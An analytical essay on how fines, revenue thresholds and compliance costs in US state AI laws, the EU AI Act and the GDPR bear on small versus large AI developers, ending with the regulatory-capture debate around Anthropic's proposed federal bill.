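The table gives the maximum penalty as a share of one year's revenue for developers that earn $20 million, $600 million and $50 billion and have 2 million, 30 million and 1 billion users respectively. It assumes that the law covers all three and that a euro is worth a dollar. Most rows show a single violation. In the two rows with a repeat uplift, the developers have committed one, two and five violations, since an older company with more products has had more chances to break a rule.

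| Cost | $20 million | $600 million | $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine of $1 million | 5% | 0.17% | 0.002% |
| 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 75% | 3% | 3% |
| $1 per user | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Fixed fine with uplift: $1 million, then $3 million each | 5% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Percentage fine with uplift: 1% of turnover, then 2% each | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Complying: one $50 million test | 250% | 8% | 0.1% |

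A fixed fine takes 2,500 times as large a share of revenue from the smallest developer as from the largest. A percentage fine takes the same share from the two larger developers, but the €15 million minimum equals three quarters of the smallest developer's annual revenue. Without the minimum, that developer would owe at most $600,000.

Legislators set such a minimum fine so that companies with few sales still have a reason to comply. It could bankrupt a small developer that regulators catch, but if the chance of being caught is one in ten, it is too low to make a $50 million test worth paying for. It works better for cheaper requirements, such as publishing a document that would cost $1 million to prepare.

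If a law charges *f* dollars per user and a developer earns *r* dollars per user, the fine takes *f* / *r* of its revenue. If a small, a medium and a large developer earn $10, $20 and $50 per user respectively, the fine takes the largest share from the small one. This pattern is likely because newcomers often give a product away to attract users, but an established company with many free users would also pay a large share of its revenue.

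An uplift for repeat offending multiplies the fine it applies to. Five violations cost the largest developer 0.03 percent of its revenue if the fine is a fixed amount, and 9 percent, or $4.5 billion, if the fine is a percentage of revenue.

The last row matters most to a small developer that intends to obey the law. Tests are run on the model, so they cost no less for a developer with few customers. Some compliance costs, such as screening customers for misuse, grow with sales, but a small company still has to build the screening system.

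Penalties affect law-abiding companies too. If each developer has a 1 percent chance each year of wrongly receiving the maximum fine, the €15 million minimum costs the smallest developer an average of 0.75 percent of its revenue, compared with 0.03 percent for the other two. A careful newcomer also benefits when fines deter its larger rivals, because a rival that isn't deterred saves $50 million that the newcomer spends.

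### The $500 million threshold

New York and California protect small developers from both costs. As Morrison Foerster explains, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also write and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. In New York, these larger developers must also help pay for the office that oversees them and, every three months, send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but switched to revenue in the amendment that cut the fines.

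A fixed revenue threshold makes a developer's costs jump at the threshold. Suppose extra duties costing $10 million a year apply above $500 million in revenue. A developer could hold down its sales to stay below that level, but this makes sense only if it gives up less than $10 million in profit. At a 20 percent profit margin, that applies to developers whose revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $550 million. A developer growing by 50 percent a year passes through that range in about three months, so the threshold probably has little effect.

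The gap below the threshold is more serious. Because both states use the previous year's revenue, a developer that earned $400 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028 could not owe these penalties until 2029. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no product might never owe them.

The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have widened the gap in duties between established companies and newcomers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it defined a frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws apply their basic duties regardless of revenue. A laboratory without sales would not have had to report even a serious incident. Spending tests, like those in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal, close part of this gap because training a frontier model requires heavy spending.

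Exempting small developers also puts larger ones at a disadvantage. If two companies build equally capable models and only the larger one has to test its model, the smaller one can release sooner. This helps newcomers compete, but some of their advantage comes from taking risks that the law forbids larger companies to take.

### Small companies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets a lower cap on fines for small and medium-sized companies, but not when they are fined as providers of general-purpose models. Article 99, which covers most violations by companies that make or use AI systems, caps fines at a percentage of turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99(6) sets the cap at whichever is lower. The table shows the effect for a company with €20 million in turnover.

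| Violation | Cap under the ordinary rule | Cap for a small company |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses of AI | €35 million | €1.4 million |
| Duties for high-risk systems | €15 million | €600,000 |
| Misleading the authorities | €7.5 million | €200,000 |
| Rules for general-purpose models (Article 101) | €15 million | €15 million |

Article 99(6) applies only to fines "referred to in this Article". Article 101, which covers the developers of general-purpose models, has no equivalent rule. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this unchanged, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the new text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A small model developer therefore has to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

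One company can fall under both rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The office fines these providers under Article 99, including its rule for small companies. A developer with €20 million in turnover could be fined up to €200,000 for misleading the office about its chatbot, but up to €15 million for misleading the Commission about the model inside it.

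On a literal reading, extending the relief to model developers could cut the maximum fine for a well-funded laboratory to zero. EU law counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A laboratory with 200 staff, €3 billion from investors and no sales meets the staff and turnover tests. It would qualify as long as no large investor held a quarter or more of it, and the rules relax that condition for some investors. Because it has no turnover, a cap of 3 percent of turnover would be zero. Although the €15 million cap is too low to deter such a laboratory, it is better than a cap of zero.

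Companies also face a jump in maximum fines when they outgrow the relief. Until July, a company just under €50 million in turnover could owe at most about €1.5 million for breaking the high-risk rules, while a larger one could owe €15 million. The amendments extended the relief to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules now jumps from €4.5 million to €15 million at about €150 million in turnover. For forbidden uses of AI, it still rises tenfold at about €50 million. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), a separate set of changes that includes lighter GDPR record-keeping for companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, calls this problem a "cliff-effect".

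Small companies had complained mainly about the cost of complying. ACT, a trade association for app developers, says in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) that its members worried the duties for high-risk systems were disproportionate for them, and it welcomes the amendments for addressing several of their objections. The amendments also postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay helps companies of every size, but most of all those that would have struggled to pay for compliance this year.

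### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR offers the best evidence on whether a strict law with large fines favours large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, hosting, audience measurement and social media features. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

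*Privacy and Market Concentration*, published in *Management Science*, reports that websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors a week after the GDPR took effect. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The increase did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that websites rather than visitors made this choice.

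By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall and persisted only in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Concentration there rose by 25.3 percent at first and by then was still 6.3 percent above its earlier level. Johnson and colleagues trust the early figures more than the later ones, because websites had been adding vendors for years and they had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. They also had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether the large vendors used their position to charge more.

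Johnson and colleagues report that Peukert and colleagues (2022) also found that concentration rose and that Google played a dominant role. Peukert's team used public data collected from the point of view of a US user. The GDPR does not protect US users, so the study measures how far European rules changed the way websites treated everyone else.

The effect on mobile apps was larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, so the losses included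 apps that people would have wanted. In the researchers' economic model, the lower rate of entry eventually reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent.

These figures come from comparing periods before and after the law. The GDPR covers any app with European users, wherever its developer is based, so the researchers had few unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes in the Play Store could therefore explain part of the decline. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business.

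These studies measure the effects of a whole law, mainly the cost of complying with it, and do not compare different penalty schedules. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and France's regulator first fined websites over cookies in December 2020, two and a half years after the market became more concentrated.

Fear of fines may still have played a part. One app developer told the researchers that he had "removed several small apps completely in order to minimize the risk". Johnson and colleagues also found that websites with a small share of European users dropped more vendors than those with a large share. They suggest this is because the GDPR bases fines on worldwide revenue. A website with $1 billion in revenue, $10 million of it from Europe, could owe up to $40 million, four times its European sales. An AI developer in the same position might decide not to offer its model in Europe,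 which would leave more of the market to companies established there.

Frontier AI differs from both markets because, whatever the law requires, few companies can afford to train a frontier model. The studies are a better guide to how customers choose a supplier. A bank that worries about its own liability may prefer a developer with a large legal department, just as websites kept using Google. A small developer could lose customers this way even if the law exempted it from every duty.

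### Many products, or many users and little revenue

Higher penalties for repeat offences fall most heavily on older companies with many products. Suppose two equally careful developers accidentally break a rule in 2 percent of their releases, and regulators catch every violation. One releases a model every month and the other releases one a year. Over eight years, the period for which the EU's Digital Markets Act counts earlier violations, the developer with monthly releases has an 86 percent chance of at least one violation, compared with 15 percent for the other.

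A developer that releases more models has more chances to commit a violation, so a penalty uplift that counts violations would punish it for its size. Rubinstein's policy of comparing the number of violations with the number of releases avoids this. It would also stop a newcomer from receiving the first-offence rate simply because it has released only one model, which might be very dangerous.

The AI Act largely leaves it to the regulator to decide how much a company's record should affect its fine. Article 100 requires the European Data Protection Supervisor to consider similar earlier infringements when it fines EU institutions. Article 99, which covers companies, does not list earlier infringements as a factor. It does list market share and the number of people affected, so an established company can expect to pay more on those grounds.

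Developers that publish their models' weights can have the opposite profile, with many users and little revenue. Suppose one earns $20 million a year from support contracts while 50 million people use its model through other companies' products. A fine of $1 per user would be $50 million, two and a half times its annual revenue, and would probably end the business. A fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $600,000, which is tiny next to the cost of a serious safety test. A fine based on what the developer spent on training would avoid both results.

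Large companies such as Meta also publish model weights. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a fine based on group turnover could be very large even if its Llama models earned nothing. A law that protected all open-weight developers would protect Meta as well as small developers.

Reach can also raise the cost of complying, because the European Commission can put a widely used model in the AI Act's systemic-risk category. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they are in this category. A small developer whose free model becomes popular could therefore face costly new duties without earning the revenue to pay for them.

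### The argument about regulatory capture

Some critics see the large laboratories' support for AI laws as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules to keep competitors out. Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually comes about this way. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

A safety rule could in principle benefit an established company by keeping out newcomers. Suppose a rule costs every developer $50 million and keeps out a newcomer that would have taken $500 million in sales from an established company. If that company's profit margin is 40 percent, the rule saves it $200 million in profit for a cost of $50 million. Its support would then be no evidence that the rule serves the public.

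Sacks repeated his criticism in October 2026, when Anthropic's draft bill was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He objects to a threshold of 10^25 training operations. If a training run of that size cost $20 million today and the price fell by a third each year, it would cost about $2.6 million in five years, which many startups could afford.

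This is a good argument against using computing power as the only test, but a much weaker one against a law that covers only developers that also have large revenue or spending. Anthropic's June framework includes such a test, so it would exempt most startups however cheap training became. How strong Sacks's warning is depends on whether the final bill has a similar test.

Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm, and investors like him own shares in startups that would be worth less if the rules applied to them. That gives them reason both to exaggerate the danger to startups and to notice it early. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, also wants a moving threshold. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), it warns that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary regulation on fairly harmless models.

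Supporters of the laws reply that penalties based on revenue fall hardest on the largest companies. This is true of the penalty itself if the law sets no high minimum. A company seeking to burden its smaller rivals with fines would ask for a fixed amount or a high minimum.

But this reply does not answer the complaint about compliance. An established company that expects to obey the law risks little by supporting a severe penalty. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and reports on its models, so it would spend less on meeting a duty to do so than a company starting from nothing. Exemptions therefore matter more to newcomers than how the penalty scales. Because the state laws have a revenue threshold, they give an established company little protection from small rivals. Europe's €15 million cap on penalties for model developers gives it more.

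Opinion does not divide neatly by company size either. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for AI rules in its October report on the state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed June's federal discussion draft. Trade groups would have had little reason to oppose a draft that simply benefited the industry, although they may represent companies other than the largest laboratories.

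Governments could also lower newcomers' compliance costs without changing the rules. Anthropic's framework suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, mainly to keep them independent of the companies they assess. The same money could pay for small developers' tests. If five developers below the $500 million threshold each needed a $50 million test every year, the tests would cost $250 million a year, and the law would no longer need to exempt those developers.
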